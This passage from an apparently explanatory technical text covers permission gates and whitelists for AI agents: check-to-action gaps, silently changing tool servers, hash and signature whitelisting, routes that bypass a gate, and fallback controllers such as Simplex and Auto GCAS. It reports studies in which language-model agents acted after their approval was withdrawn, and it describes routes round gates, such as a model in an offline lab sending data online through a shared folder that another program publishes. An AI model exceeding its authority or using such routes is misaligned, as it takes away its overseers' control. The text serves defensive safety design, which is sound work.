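The server's whitelist also depends on an unwritten condition. The engineers allowed the agent to delete files older than seven days from the scratch folder because every program used the folder for temporary files at the time. Another team later ran out of space elsewhere and started saving customers' signed contracts there. Its program writes each contract once and then reads it for months.

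After a week, the first contracts pass the age limit, and the agent deletes them the next time the disk fills up. The gate allows this because each file's folder and age meet its conditions. The folder and range of ages in the logs are the same as before. If 200 of the 1,000 files old enough to delete are contracts, and the agent picks from the 1,000 at random, one deletion in five destroys live data, compared with none before the change.

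The engineers could prevent this by enforcing the precondition. If only approved programs can write to the scratch folder, the other team's program will fail on its first day, when the cause is easy to find and no contracts have been lost.

Alternatively, the gate could check before each deletion that no program still needs the file. This would work only if programs registered the files they need somewhere the gate can read, and if no program began to need the file between the check and the deletion.

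### Changes between the check and the action

Even if the gate checks every precondition, conditions can change before the action takes effect. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. In the earlier disk example, compiling a report adds at most 20 GB to a 100 GB disk, so the gate permits it when less than 80 GB is in use. Suppose the gate approves a report at 78 GB, but the agent takes an hour to start compiling it. Other programs may write 5 GB in that hour, and the report could then bring the total to 103 GB. To allow for the delay, the gate would have to refuse reports once 75 GB is in use. In general, an action must be safe in every state that could arise before it takes effect.

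In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built TOCTOU-Bench to study the problem in language-model agents. They started with AgentDojo's 97 tasks and removed those about prompt injection and those needing fewer than two tool calls, since the problem requires a check followed by a use. This left 66 tasks. They examined the correct sequence of calls for each and labelled 56 tasks as potentially vulnerable. In these, an early call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call depends on it being unchanged.

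They tried three countermeasures:

- Prompt rewriting uses a language model to rephrase the user's request in a way that discourages plans with a gap between checking and acting. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- State integrity monitoring uses GPT-4o to label in advance which pairs of tools could create a gap. If the agent is about to complete such a pair, the monitor stops it and alerts the user. This is in effect a denylist of pairs, and it missed most of the vulnerable sequences. It detected 25% of them in AgentDojo's own solutions and 14% in the agent's plans.
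- Tool fusing turns two calls into a single operation, so the model doesn't have to interpret the first result before making the second call. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight to about five, which could easily be due to chance. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain why only 12% of the runs counted as vulnerable when 55 of the 66 plans did. They labeled where a change could do harm, but didn't make any such changes to test how the agent would respond.

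Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, did make such changes when they tested 10 open-source web-browsing agents on nine specially built pages and five real websites. On one page, the agent had to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The page showed $500 when the agent looked, but the price rose to $700 while the agent was planning. All 10 agents bought the ticket anyway.

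Three of the agents coped with layout changes, such as a pop-up covering a button, because they select page elements directly instead of clicking a position on the screen. This did not help with the ticket, where the button was still the right one and only the price had changed.

Jiang and colleagues then gave one agent a monitor that records changes to the page during planning and cancels the action if it finds any. All 14 cases caused a failure without the monitor, but none did when each was tried 10 times with it. A warning in the agent's instructions made no difference.

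The monitor still left a gap of about 0.13 seconds, compared with around 10 seconds of planning, because browsers offer no way to check a page and click on it in a single step. Jiang and colleagues argue that an attacker couldn't predict when such a short gap would occur. They acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can trigger the monitor. It added less than 0.05 seconds per step, but they didn't measure how much ordinary work it interrupts.

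### Which changes should stop an action

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how often different checks block harmless work. They used 16 database operations, such as restarting a failed job or deleting an unused file. After the agent read a record, another program changed something before the agent could act. Suppose the agent is about to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation. The snapshot is still fit to promote if somebody updates its audit record, but not if it fails a new validation. Either change gives a new version number to the record the agent read.

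The experimenters timed the changes to fall between the check and the write. Some tests used the correct action each time.

| What the database checks as it writes | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Actions completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Nothing in the system has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record has the same version number | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
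| The conditions that make the action safe still hold | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The check and the write have to happen in one step. When the software checked the conditions first and wrote afterwards, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. When changes arrived at random times instead, this method allowed unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. A short gap between the check and the write may therefore cause little trouble when changes are random, but the check offers no protection if a change lands in that gap.

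Zheng and colleagues also found that the language model shouldn't keep track of the version number. When the check relied on the number the model put in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because the models sometimes gave a different number from the one they had seen and it happened to match the new version. When the software around the model kept the number, there were no unsafe writes.

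Checking the conditions works only if the list of conditions is complete. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their conditions didn't cover, and the check let all five through in every trial. In one, which closely resembles the scratch folder case, the agent deletes a previously unused file just after another job has begun to refer to it. The database stores references in a separate table, so the file's own record and version number stay the same, and the version check misses the change too.

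Allowing deletion only when a file had no references protected files whose references were already in the database. But if a job was still adding its reference when the deletion began, the check could use an earlier view of the database, and the file was lost in all 100 trials. Making both programs lock the file's record before going ahead fixed this. The deletion then had to wait until the job had added its reference, and no referenced file was lost in 100 trials. Files without references were still deleted, with a typical delay of about 0.2 milliseconds.

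This repair works only if every program that can add a reference uses the lock. On the server, the gate could check the register of needed files carefully and still delete a contract if the other team's program ignored the lock.

The agent can also lose permission before it acts. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a software release with the owner's approval. The owner withdraws that approval before the release is published, but the software hasn't changed, so a check of its version passes and the agent publishes it without permission.

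Checking the approval and the version separately can also fail. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and the manager approves the change again but then withdraws the second approval. The first approval is still active and version 8 is current, so both checks pass, even though no active approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires a complete set of current evidence that belongs to one approval and covers the exact action. The service has to check this evidence in the same step that carries out the action.

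Santos-Grueiro's experiments suggest that agents can't be relied on to notice such changes themselves. When nobody told them that their authority had changed, all five tested models usually went ahead without authority, even when they had a tool that would have shown the change. In a set of coding tasks, the owner withdrew approval for 12 releases. A service that checked only the software's version published all 12, while one that also checked the approval published none. In 11 of the 12 cases with the second service, the agent instead published to a separately approved test site, as its instructions allowed.

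Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that software treats authorization as "checked once and trusted forever" in permissions, web pages and installed plugins alike. The gap between check and action can be much longer for agents that remember facts from earlier tasks, since they may act on something they read days before. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) shows that unannounced changes can lead such agents to act on the wrong target, and proposes guards that look up the current facts without altering anything.

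## When the thing behind a permission changes

On the server, the listed action "restart a service" runs a script. Suppose a service keeps failing to start because of leftover data, so an administrator adds a line to the script to erase the service's stored data before each restart. The next time the agent proposes a restart, the gate checks that the agent may restart this service and that no conversion is running, then lets the script run. The service loses its data, although nobody has changed the whitelist.

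The engineers approved what the script did, but the gate identifies the script by its name. A gate has to identify a permitted action by something it can check, such as a name, location or signature, and most such identifiers can stay the same when the behaviour changes.

### How a whitelist recognises a program

Sedgewick and colleagues describe five attributes that a whitelist can use to recognise a program file, including the publisher's digital signature and a cryptographic hash. The signature shows that whoever holds the publisher's secret key signed exactly this file. The hash is a short value calculated from the file's contents, and changing even one character of the file gives a different hash.

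| What the whitelist records | After an honest update | After a malicious replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Path (the folder that holds the file) | The new version runs | Any file in the folder runs, so the entry is safe only if nobody but trusted administrators can write there |
| Filename | The new version runs if it keeps its name | A harmful file with the same name runs |
| File size | The gate blocks the new version if its size has changed | A harmful file of the same size runs |
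| Publisher's signature | The new version runs | The gate blocks the file unless somebody signed it with the publisher's key |
| Cryptographic hash | The gate blocks the new version until somebody adds its hash | The gate blocks the file |

Only the hash limits the permission to the contents that the engineers examined, so it fails with every update. Sedgewick and colleagues warn that this can cause problems for organisations that install security fixes quickly, because the whitelist may block the repaired program as unknown. Somebody also has to remove old hashes, or the whitelist will keep permitting versions with known weaknesses.

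A program's path and publisher seldom change when the program does, so a whitelist based on them needs much less upkeep. This also means that a program stays permitted after its contents change, even if nobody has examined the new contents. A rule that accepts a publisher's signature also permits the publisher's other programs and outdated versions.

Sedgewick and colleagues suggest using the signature to confirm that an update is genuine and then adding its hash to the whitelist. Many products automate the last step. An administrator names a trusted updater, such as the software that installs security fixes, and the product whitelists every file the updater adds or modifies. The hashes then protect against changes by anyone except the updater, but they no longer show that a person has judged the new version safe.

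A hash check would have caught the edit to the restart script, but it would also have blocked restarts after somebody corrected a spelling mistake in a comment. It would have covered only the script. If the script calls a separate clean-up program, or reads a settings file that lists what to delete, either can change while the script's hash stays the same. Some whitelisting products can't tell one script from another, so they can only permit or block every script in a given language.

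### Two suppliers whose signatures misled their customers

Bit9 sold whitelisting software to companies. In February 2013 it announced that attackers had used one of its code-signing certificates to sign malicious software, which reached three of its customers. Bit9 revoked the certificate and said it had neglected to install its own product on a handful of its computers.

The signatures on those files were mathematically valid. A whitelist that accepted everything signed by Bit9 could not distinguish them from Bit9's own products, because it depended on the unwritten assumption that only Bit9 could use the certificate. A list of hashes would have blocked the files, since nobody had approved them.

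Hashes would have been less help to customers of SolarWinds, which makes network management software. In December 2020 the company disclosed that attackers had inserted malicious code into updates of its Orion product released between March and June of that year. The updates came from the real supplier and had its real signature. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version.

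A strict whitelist would have blocked such an update at first, because its hash was new. An administrator would have checked the signature, found it genuine and added the hash, as the NIST guide suggests. The signature was good evidence of who had released the update, but SolarWinds itself didn't know what the update contained. Refusing all updates would also have been unsafe, because customers would have kept every weakness that later versions fixed.

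### How often agents' tools change

Language-model agents increasingly use tools that other people write and run. Many of these tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A tool server, a program that offers one or more tools, publishes each tool's name, a description, and a schema for the arguments it accepts. Users often approve a tool once, by name.

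In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined all 21,643 tool servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or network addresses. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. At least half of the servers that changed first did so within a day of publication, so a user's review could be out of date within a day.

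Most of these silent changes were probably harmless, since even a rewritten description counts as a change. The 370 servers (4.2%) that moved to a different host under the same name are more serious. An agent allowed to use one of these servers now sends its requests, and any data in them, to another machine, and the protocol doesn't notify the user. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

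Silent changes may also be a sign of careless maintenance. Servers with such changes had about three times the odds of being flagged for a serious security weakness by a scanner that searches source code for suspicious patterns. A manual check confirmed only 56% of a sample of the scanner's findings.

In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) followed the same registry for 89 days and found lower rates of change. About 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, and 3.3% changed their description. Three quarters of the servers with enough observations never changed, and the most active 5% produced 61% of the changes. Kraishan's percentages are higher partly because they leave out servers with only one version and cover up to eleven months.

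Bharti found that re-examining the 5% of servers that had changed most often in the past would catch only about a fifth of the already known servers whose descriptions changed next, because few servers had any earlier description change to rank them by.

Neither census could measure changes in what the tools do, because the registry doesn't record the tools' definitions, let alone their behaviour.

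### Updates that give a tool more power

In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) installed 604 releases of 39 tool-server packages, published over 21 months, and compared the tools' schemas in each release with those in the next. In one case, a tool for running commands accepted a command and a time limit. The next version also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. Engineers who had worked out which commands were safe had done so for one particular shell.

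Software developers usually ask whether an update is backward compatible, meaning that every call that used to work still works. Let V be the set of calls the old version accepts and V′ the set the new version accepts. The update is compatible if

V ⊆ V′

A whitelist needs roughly the opposite. The new version should accept nothing that the old one refused:

V′ ⊆ V

A new optional argument meets the first condition but violates the second. Ameur and colleagues propose a rule that refines the second condition and also accounts for calls that omit an argument, since the tool then sets the value itself.

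Of the 1,197 schema changes in the study, 580 were backward compatible, and 412 of those widened what the tool accepted. At least 76 added or widened an argument that affects what the tool acts on, where data goes or how the tool runs. These changes were concentrated in a few servers, so the study shows that they happen but doesn't give a rate for tools in general.

The next table shows how often each rule would have asked the user to approve an existing tool again.

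| When the user has to approve again | Requests | Changes the rule lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Any part of the tool's definition changes | 2,004 | Changes in behaviour behind the same definition |
| The schema changes | 1,197 | Those, and changes accompanied only by a new description |
| The new version accepts something new, or the software can't tell | 645 | Those, and changes in behaviour that come with a narrower schema |
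| Some old calls stop working | 617 | All 412 compatible changes that widened a tool |

The narrower rule requires user approval about a third as often as the strictest one and still catches every increase in authority visible in the schema, provided its checking software works correctly. Ameur and colleagues tested an earlier version of that software on 600 artificial changes whose correct answers they could calculate, and it missed 27 of the 330 that gave a tool more authority. After they repaired it, it missed none but still requested approval for 46% of the changes that added no authority. They also concede that 645 requests could lead users to approve updates without reading them.

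Ameur and colleagues examined eight programs that connect agents to tools or scan those tools for problems. They could determine what six of the programs do when a tool's schema widens, and none of those six required new approval. One program could report that a tool had changed, but only if the developer switched that feature on.

### The same call with a different effect

A tool's behaviour can change without any change in the call. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, compared two releases of a tool server for GitHub. When an agent creates a repository, which stores a project's files, by giving only its name, version 1.3 makes the repository public and version 1.4 makes it private.

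Suppose an agent reads the description from version 1.4 and correctly leaves out the privacy setting. While the call waits for approval, the operator rolls back to version 1.3 because of an unrelated fault. The person approves the call, and the project becomes public. The gate could check the tool's name and every argument without finding anything wrong.

The two versions in this example had different descriptions, but two releases of DBHub, a tool for working with databases, had the same relevant description. In read-only mode, one release changed the database in response to a call that the other refused. Comparing descriptions or schemas can't reveal such a difference.

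The obvious protection is pinning, which means recording the exact version and refusing any other. Kim and Kang compared it with two alternatives on six calls that were waiting when the version changed. Under the new version, three of the calls would still have created private repositories and three would have created public ones. Pinning stopped all six. One alternative, approving the replacement version as a whole, let all six through, and three of them created public repositories.

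Their own method judges the replacement separately for each call. When the agent proposes a call, the gate records the version the agent saw and at most one possible replacement. The replacement qualifies only if an analysis of its source code shows that its effects on that call stay within what the call was meant to do. The gate may use it only after the original version has gone out of service, and adding another replacement later requires a new call. This method completed the three private calls and stopped the three public ones.

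Six calls are enough to show that pinning can be needlessly strict, but too few to show how often it is. The method also needs the source code and a reviewed description of how to analyse it. Kim and Kang wrote four such descriptions for 32 official releases. The descriptions worked unchanged for 29 releases, and the other three needed further review.

### Testing behaviour instead of identity

When a tool runs on somebody else's machine, the gate has no file to hash and can only observe how the tool answers. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording a trusted tool's answers to a set of test inputs when the tool is approved. Later, the gate sends some of the same inputs and refuses the tool if its answers differ too much from the recorded ones.

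Suppose a changed tool answers differently on a fraction φ of the test inputs, and the gate picks m of them at random. The chance that at least one test reveals the change is about

1 − (1 − φ)ᵐ

If a tool's answers have changed on 1% of inputs, about 300 tests give a 95% chance of catching the change, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule. This assumes that an unchanged tool always gives the same answers and that the gate rejects the tool after a single mismatch. If a tool's answers normally vary, the gate has to allow some mismatches and needs more tests.

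Chen and colleagues tried the check on 16 tasks in which an agent used tools for calculations and unit conversions. They replaced the genuine tools with versions that sometimes gave wrong values. The agent received 93 wrong values without the check and 20 with it, and the number of affected tasks fell from 15 to 9. The check never refused a genuine tool. The benchmark's usual measure scored every task as a success in both cases, so it did not detect the wrong values.

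All 20 remaining errors came from two tools. One calculated with a table of numbers that the agent had stored earlier, but the test inputs named a table that didn't exist. The genuine and altered versions both correctly reported that the table was missing, and more tests of that kind would have had the same result. For the other tool, the software could generate only seven different test inputs, none of which tested the altered part.

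The check is easy to run on a calculator, but testing an action means performing it, so the engineers would have to test the restart script on a disposable copy of the server. The original and edited scripts might return the same message, "service restarted", so the test would reveal the erasure only if it compared the service's stored data before and after. A tool that returns correct answers while sending a copy of the user's data elsewhere would also pass a check of its answers.

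Chen and colleagues also followed 59 real tools for eleven weeks, repeating the same inputs while keeping the version numbers fixed. Seven tools gave different answers over time. Three of these reported the weather or air quality, where new answers are expected. A tool that recommends pages from Amazon's technical documentation gave slightly different answers after a day and completely different ones by day 55. The answers from two other tools on the same server didn't change.

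The other three tools changed when Chen and colleagues reinstalled them under the same version numbers. Their packages accept a range of versions of an input-checking library, so the installer probably picked a different one. The only visible difference was the wording of error messages, but the installation process would not have prevented a more serious change in the library, and a whitelist entry for "this package, this version" would still have permitted it. To keep the contents of an approved package from changing, engineers also have to record the exact version and hash of everything it depends on.

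### Approved websites

Permission to visit a web domain covers whatever its owner publishes there in the future. On sites where anybody can post, such as code-hosting sites and forums, it also covers what strangers publish. If engineers approve a domain because it hosts a database's documentation, the agent may also read a page there that somebody wrote to mislead it. The domain can also pass to a new owner if the old one stops paying for it.

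Requests also carry data out. An agent that is allowed to upload files to a storage service because the company has an account there could upload them to someone else's account on the same service, unless the gate checks the account as well as the domain. Engineers can narrow an entry to particular pages or accounts. They could also record a hash of a page's contents, but then the agent would lose access whenever the owner changed the page, even to correct a typing error.

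### New routes that the gate doesn't cover

In all these cases, the agent's action still passed through the gate. The safety proof also requires every effect to pass through the gate. That stopped being true on the server when the company connected the on-call message channel to a program that carries out requests.

Whitelists have caused trouble in Linux containers, both by blocking harmless new behaviour and by missing effects they should have covered. A container runs a program apart from the rest of the machine but shares the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs use system calls to have the kernel open files, start processes and so on. By default, Docker, a widely used container system, allows only the system calls on its whitelist.

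In August 2021, a new version of glibc, the standard library that most Linux programs rely on, began creating threads (parts of a program that run side by side) with a newer system call, clone3. Docker's whitelist did not include clone3, so programs that had worked for years stopped working in containers with the new library, even though their code and their use of threads had not changed.

The filter can't read the part of memory that holds the new call's options, so it can't distinguish an ordinary new thread from some of the more powerful requests that the whitelist restricts. Instead of permitting the call for everyone, Docker's developers changed the filter's error from one meaning that the program lacked permission to one meaning that the call didn't exist. The library had stopped at the permission error, but after the new error it tried the older call, which the filter could inspect.

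Another kernel interface, io_uring, caused the opposite worry, that the whitelist would allow too much. Linux added it in 2019 to make reading and writing faster. A program puts its requests in a queue shared with the kernel, which carries them out. The filter checks the system calls that set up and run the queue, but not the requests in it, so a program can do some things without making the system calls that the whitelist was written to control. Docker's default whitelist included io_uring until late 2023, when its developers removed it, mainly because researchers had found many security flaws in the interface.

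New routes can also appear around software that people watch much more closely. Suppose a laboratory tests a model on a computer with no internet connection, and the model saves its results to a shared folder. If somebody later sets up a program that publishes the folder's contents online, the model can send data to the internet by saving it in the folder.

One response is to move the gate closer to the effect, so that it covers more of the routes to it. Rashidi describes ceLLMate, a system for agents that use web browsers. It checks the requests that the browser sends to a website instead of the agent's clicks and keystrokes, because any change to the site's data has to arrive as a request. Similarly, a gate in front of the server's disk would catch the deletion of a backup whether it came from the agent's own command, an edited script or the program behind the message channel.

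A gate in that position has less information about what the agent is trying to do. It receives a process's request to delete a file, but the request may not include which user asked for the deletion or whether it is part of a restart or a clean-up. Engineers can keep both gates, using the outer one to check the agent's proposals and the inner one to protect the few things that no listed action should ever touch.

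## What the system does when no listed action fits

The server's scratch folder is empty, but the disk keeps filling with customers' uploads, which no listed action may delete. The gate refuses every unlisted proposal, as intended. The agent can still read the logs, restart services and message the engineer, but none of these frees any space. Overnight the disk fills up, the server stops and customers can't pay.

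A gap in a whitelist can therefore cause harm as well as inconvenience. Engineers can revise the list later, but the system needs a fallback action until then, and there are four main options.

| Fallback action | What happens on the server | What it assumes about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse and wait | The gate blocks unlisted actions while other programs keep writing | Nothing bad happens if nobody acts |
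| Switch to a simpler trusted controller | A short script pauses the services that write to the disk, one after another | The script can still recover from the present state |
| Carry out an emergency manoeuvre | The server stops accepting data at once, which also stops payments | The emergency is real, and the manoeuvre does less harm than it prevents |
| Ask a person | The engineer on call gets a message | Somebody answers in time and understands what they are approving |

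Waiting suits systems that are stable when left alone. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe how designers look for a condition that a vehicle can stay in indefinitely. A car can park, and a drone that takes off vertically can land. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so it may wait by flying in circles, but only until its fuel runs out. The server is more like the aircraft, because its disk fills up while the agent waits.

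### Switching while recovery is still possible

The Simplex architecture pairs an agent that nobody can fully verify with a simpler backup controller that engineers trust. A gate switches control between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a set R of recoverable states. Every state in R meets the safety requirements, and if the backup takes over in R, it keeps the system in R from then on. R is usually smaller than the safe set G, because G includes states that only a more capable controller could keep safe.

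In its basic form, the gate repeats three steps:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The gate predicts the state that would follow.
3. If that state is in R, the gate allows the action. Otherwise the backup acts instead.

If the system starts in R, it stays there. An allowed action leads to another state in R, and if an action is refused, the backup acts from a state it can handle. The backup's action is always available, which meets the condition that W(s) is never empty.

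Suppose the trusted script on the server takes half an hour to pause the services, and the gate checks the disk once an hour. As before, the disk has a capacity of 100 GB and other programs write at most 5 GB an hour. They could write up to 2.5 GB while the script runs, so the script succeeds only if it starts when disk usage is below 97.5 GB. Those usage levels make up R. The agent may wait another hour only if usage will be below 97.5 GB at the next check, so it must be below 92.5 GB now. Once usage reaches 92.5 GB, the gate has to start the script.

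An administrator might set the alarm at 98 GB, but the disk could then reach 100.5 GB before the script finished. The earlier threshold also depends on the environment model staying accurate. If another team installs a program that raises the writing rate to 15 GB an hour, the disk could go from 92 GB to full between two checks.

Moving machines can pass the point of no return long before anything looks wrong. A car travelling at speed v, with brakes that slow it at rate b, needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. If it is heading for a wall at distance d and can't steer away, its state is recoverable only if

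v² ≤ 2bd

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 35 metres from a wall, it hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time.

Working out R is the hard part. Engineers can calculate it in advance, but Hobbs and colleagues say that this becomes impractical for complicated systems and often yields a region much smaller than the true one. Engineers can instead simulate the backup before each step, as Bastani's shield did for the cart and pole. If the backup fails to find a new route to a safe state, it can follow the last route that passed the check, so an unverified program can propose the routes. Longer simulations cover more states but are more sensitive to errors in the model.

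More recent designs still face this difficulty. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the switching rule is limited by how well engineers can describe the recoverable region. One-step-ahead checks take little computing time but become overcautious if the certified region is small.

Engineers also have to decide when the agent gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the state looks safe, it may head straight for the boundary again, and control can switch back and forth between the agent and the backup. Hobbs and colleagues describe designs that keep the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time passing or a person giving approval.

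The guarantee also requires the gate and the backup to run correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, which here is the agent. A backup that shares the agent's faults adds little protection. Ariane 5's backup unit ran the same software as the active unit and failed before it did.

### The F-16's automatic recovery

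In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice warning to pull up played in the cockpit, and the instructor shouted over the radio from another aircraft. During the instructor's third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

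The pilot takes the role of the agent here, and the backup controller can perform one manoeuvre. The system uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital map of the terrain to predict the path of a recovery. When that path, with a buffer added, would meet the ground, the system takes over. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, credits the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots between its introduction in 2014 and July 2020. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a higher count, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped develop the system, and a count of saves isn't a success rate. Still, a case like the one in Arizona is strong evidence, because an unconscious pilot seconds from the ground has hardly any other way to survive. Ground collisions have historically accounted for 75%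 of F-16 pilot deaths. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the Air Force is expanding and upgrading the system.

The fallback action has preconditions of its own, like any listed action. Hobbs and colleagues give the system's priorities, in order, as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". The system must not take over during aerial refuelling or landing, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. It also stays inactive if a subsystem it relies on has failed. If the navigation unit wrongly reported which way was up, for example, the recovery could roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground.

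The designers also had to keep the system from intervening too early. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they felt they had to. From this the designers derived a limit of 1.5 seconds. They don't count a takeover as a nuisance if it happens less than 1.5 seconds before the point where a recovery would scrape the ground. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. A larger buffer would make each recovery safer, but it might protect fewer people if it led pilots to do this.

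Auto GCAS works against one well-defined danger, on a map that rarely changes, with a manoeuvre that pilots already know. A second danger complicates the choice of manoeuvre, because a low-flying jet that dives to avoid another aircraft could hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe two solutions. An integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it costs more and takes longer to build. Separate systems are easier to verify, but something has to choose between them when they conflict, and dealing with the most urgent danger first may send the jet through a forbidden zone.

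### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Fortune (2024) reports that the taxi ran over her and stopped. Its software classified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over with the woman pinned between its wheels. It dragged her 20 feet and severely injured her.

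Pulling over after a minor collision is usually reasonable, since a car stopped in the road can cause another crash, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises the findings of Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise. The software failed to detect where the pedestrian was and misjudged both which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. Together, these errors led the car to drive on instead of making an emergency stop.

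Cruise recalled the software that November. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, quotes the company as saying the defect could make the car try to pull over after some collisions "instead of remaining stationary". Cruise said this could happen when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path. The recall covered software versions used in 950 vehicles.

Staying still would have been safer, but the car pulled over because it had misunderstood the crash. Fallback actions are generally vulnerable to such mistakes because they tend to run when something has already gone wrong. A collision is a sign that the car may have misunderstood its surroundings, so the fallback should rely on that understanding as little as possible. Staying still relies on it less than driving to the kerb does.

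Staying still can also be wrong, for instance on a railway crossing. Auto GCAS can stay inactive when its information is unreliable because there is usually a conscious pilot to fly the aircraft. The taxi had nobody on board to take over if doing nothing was the wrong choice.

### Asking a mentor

A system that can't tell which fallback is safe can ask somebody who may know. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied when this is enough to prevent irreparable harm. At each step the agent observes a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of avoiding it throughout:

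μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

where μ_t is the probability at step t and T is the number of steps. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

Plaut and colleagues require the agent's total regret to approach zero, so that over a long enough run the agent is nearly as safe as its mentor. They also require the share of steps on which it asks for help to approach zero. Learning theory usually requires only that the average loss per step approach zero. That is a weaker goal, because an agent that made 1,000 errors in a million steps would have an error rate of 0.1%, but one of those errors could be the catastrophe.

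To learn anything from the answers, the agent has to apply them to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that this costs little if the situations are close. If x is the current situation and x′ is an earlier one, using the mentor's action for x′ lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

L × the distance between x and x′

where L is a constant. Suppose the engineer approved an action with 60 GB on the disk, and L is 0.1 percentage points per gigabyte. Taking the same action at 70 GB then adds at most one percentage point of risk.

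This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Intuitively, a mentor whose behaviour follows no learnable pattern may act differently in every unfamiliar region, so an agent that seldom asks has to guess in most of them.

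The positive result also requires the mentor's behaviour to belong to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are never fatal. For such a class, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that meets both goals by asking for help, which makes up for the danger of trial and error.

The theorem describes what happens as the number of steps grows. It compares the agent with a mentor who may also make mistakes, but who answers immediately and always follows the same policy. The comparison uses the same sequence of situations for both, so it doesn't penalise the agent for getting into trouble that the mentor would have avoided. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda by Plaut, describes a later theorem that covers actions with lasting effects on the environment, but with the weaker goal that average regret approaches zero.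 Plaut acknowledges that the algorithm has to measure the similarity between situations perfectly, which is unrealistic.

The difficulty on the server is choosing what to measure. Two moments may match in disk use, hour and workload even though a database conversion is running in only one of them. If the measurements leave out the conversion, the assumption about similar situations fails, and nothing prompts the agent to ask.

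The video game CoinRun shows how hard it can be for an agent to recognise when to ask for help. The agent has to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. Plaut and his collaborators let the agent hand over to a mentor for the rest of the level. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random. Two simple rules did somewhat better. Under the first, the agent asked when it gave no action a high enough probability. Under the second, it had a fixed chance of asking at every step, so it was more likely to ask on levels that took a long time. Plaut notes that the second rule worked only because running to the wall did no harm.

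For cases without a mentor, Plaut describes an agent that chooses between its usual policy and a safe fallback that earns no reward. It tries the usual policy in familiar situations first, then gradually in less familiar ones. Its average regret provably approaches zero, but the proof assumes that a safe fallback is always available, which the server lacks.

### Telling an agent to quit

Stopping is simpler than asking, since nobody has to answer. Plaut and his collaborators tested whether language-model agents would quit risky tasks if told they could. They used 12 models and 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Each model did every task three times, once with the standard instructions, once with a sentence saying it could quit, and once with detailed instructions requiring it to quit in certain cases, such as when it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed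 more information to act safely. Another language model scored each run for safety and helpfulness, both from 0 to 3.

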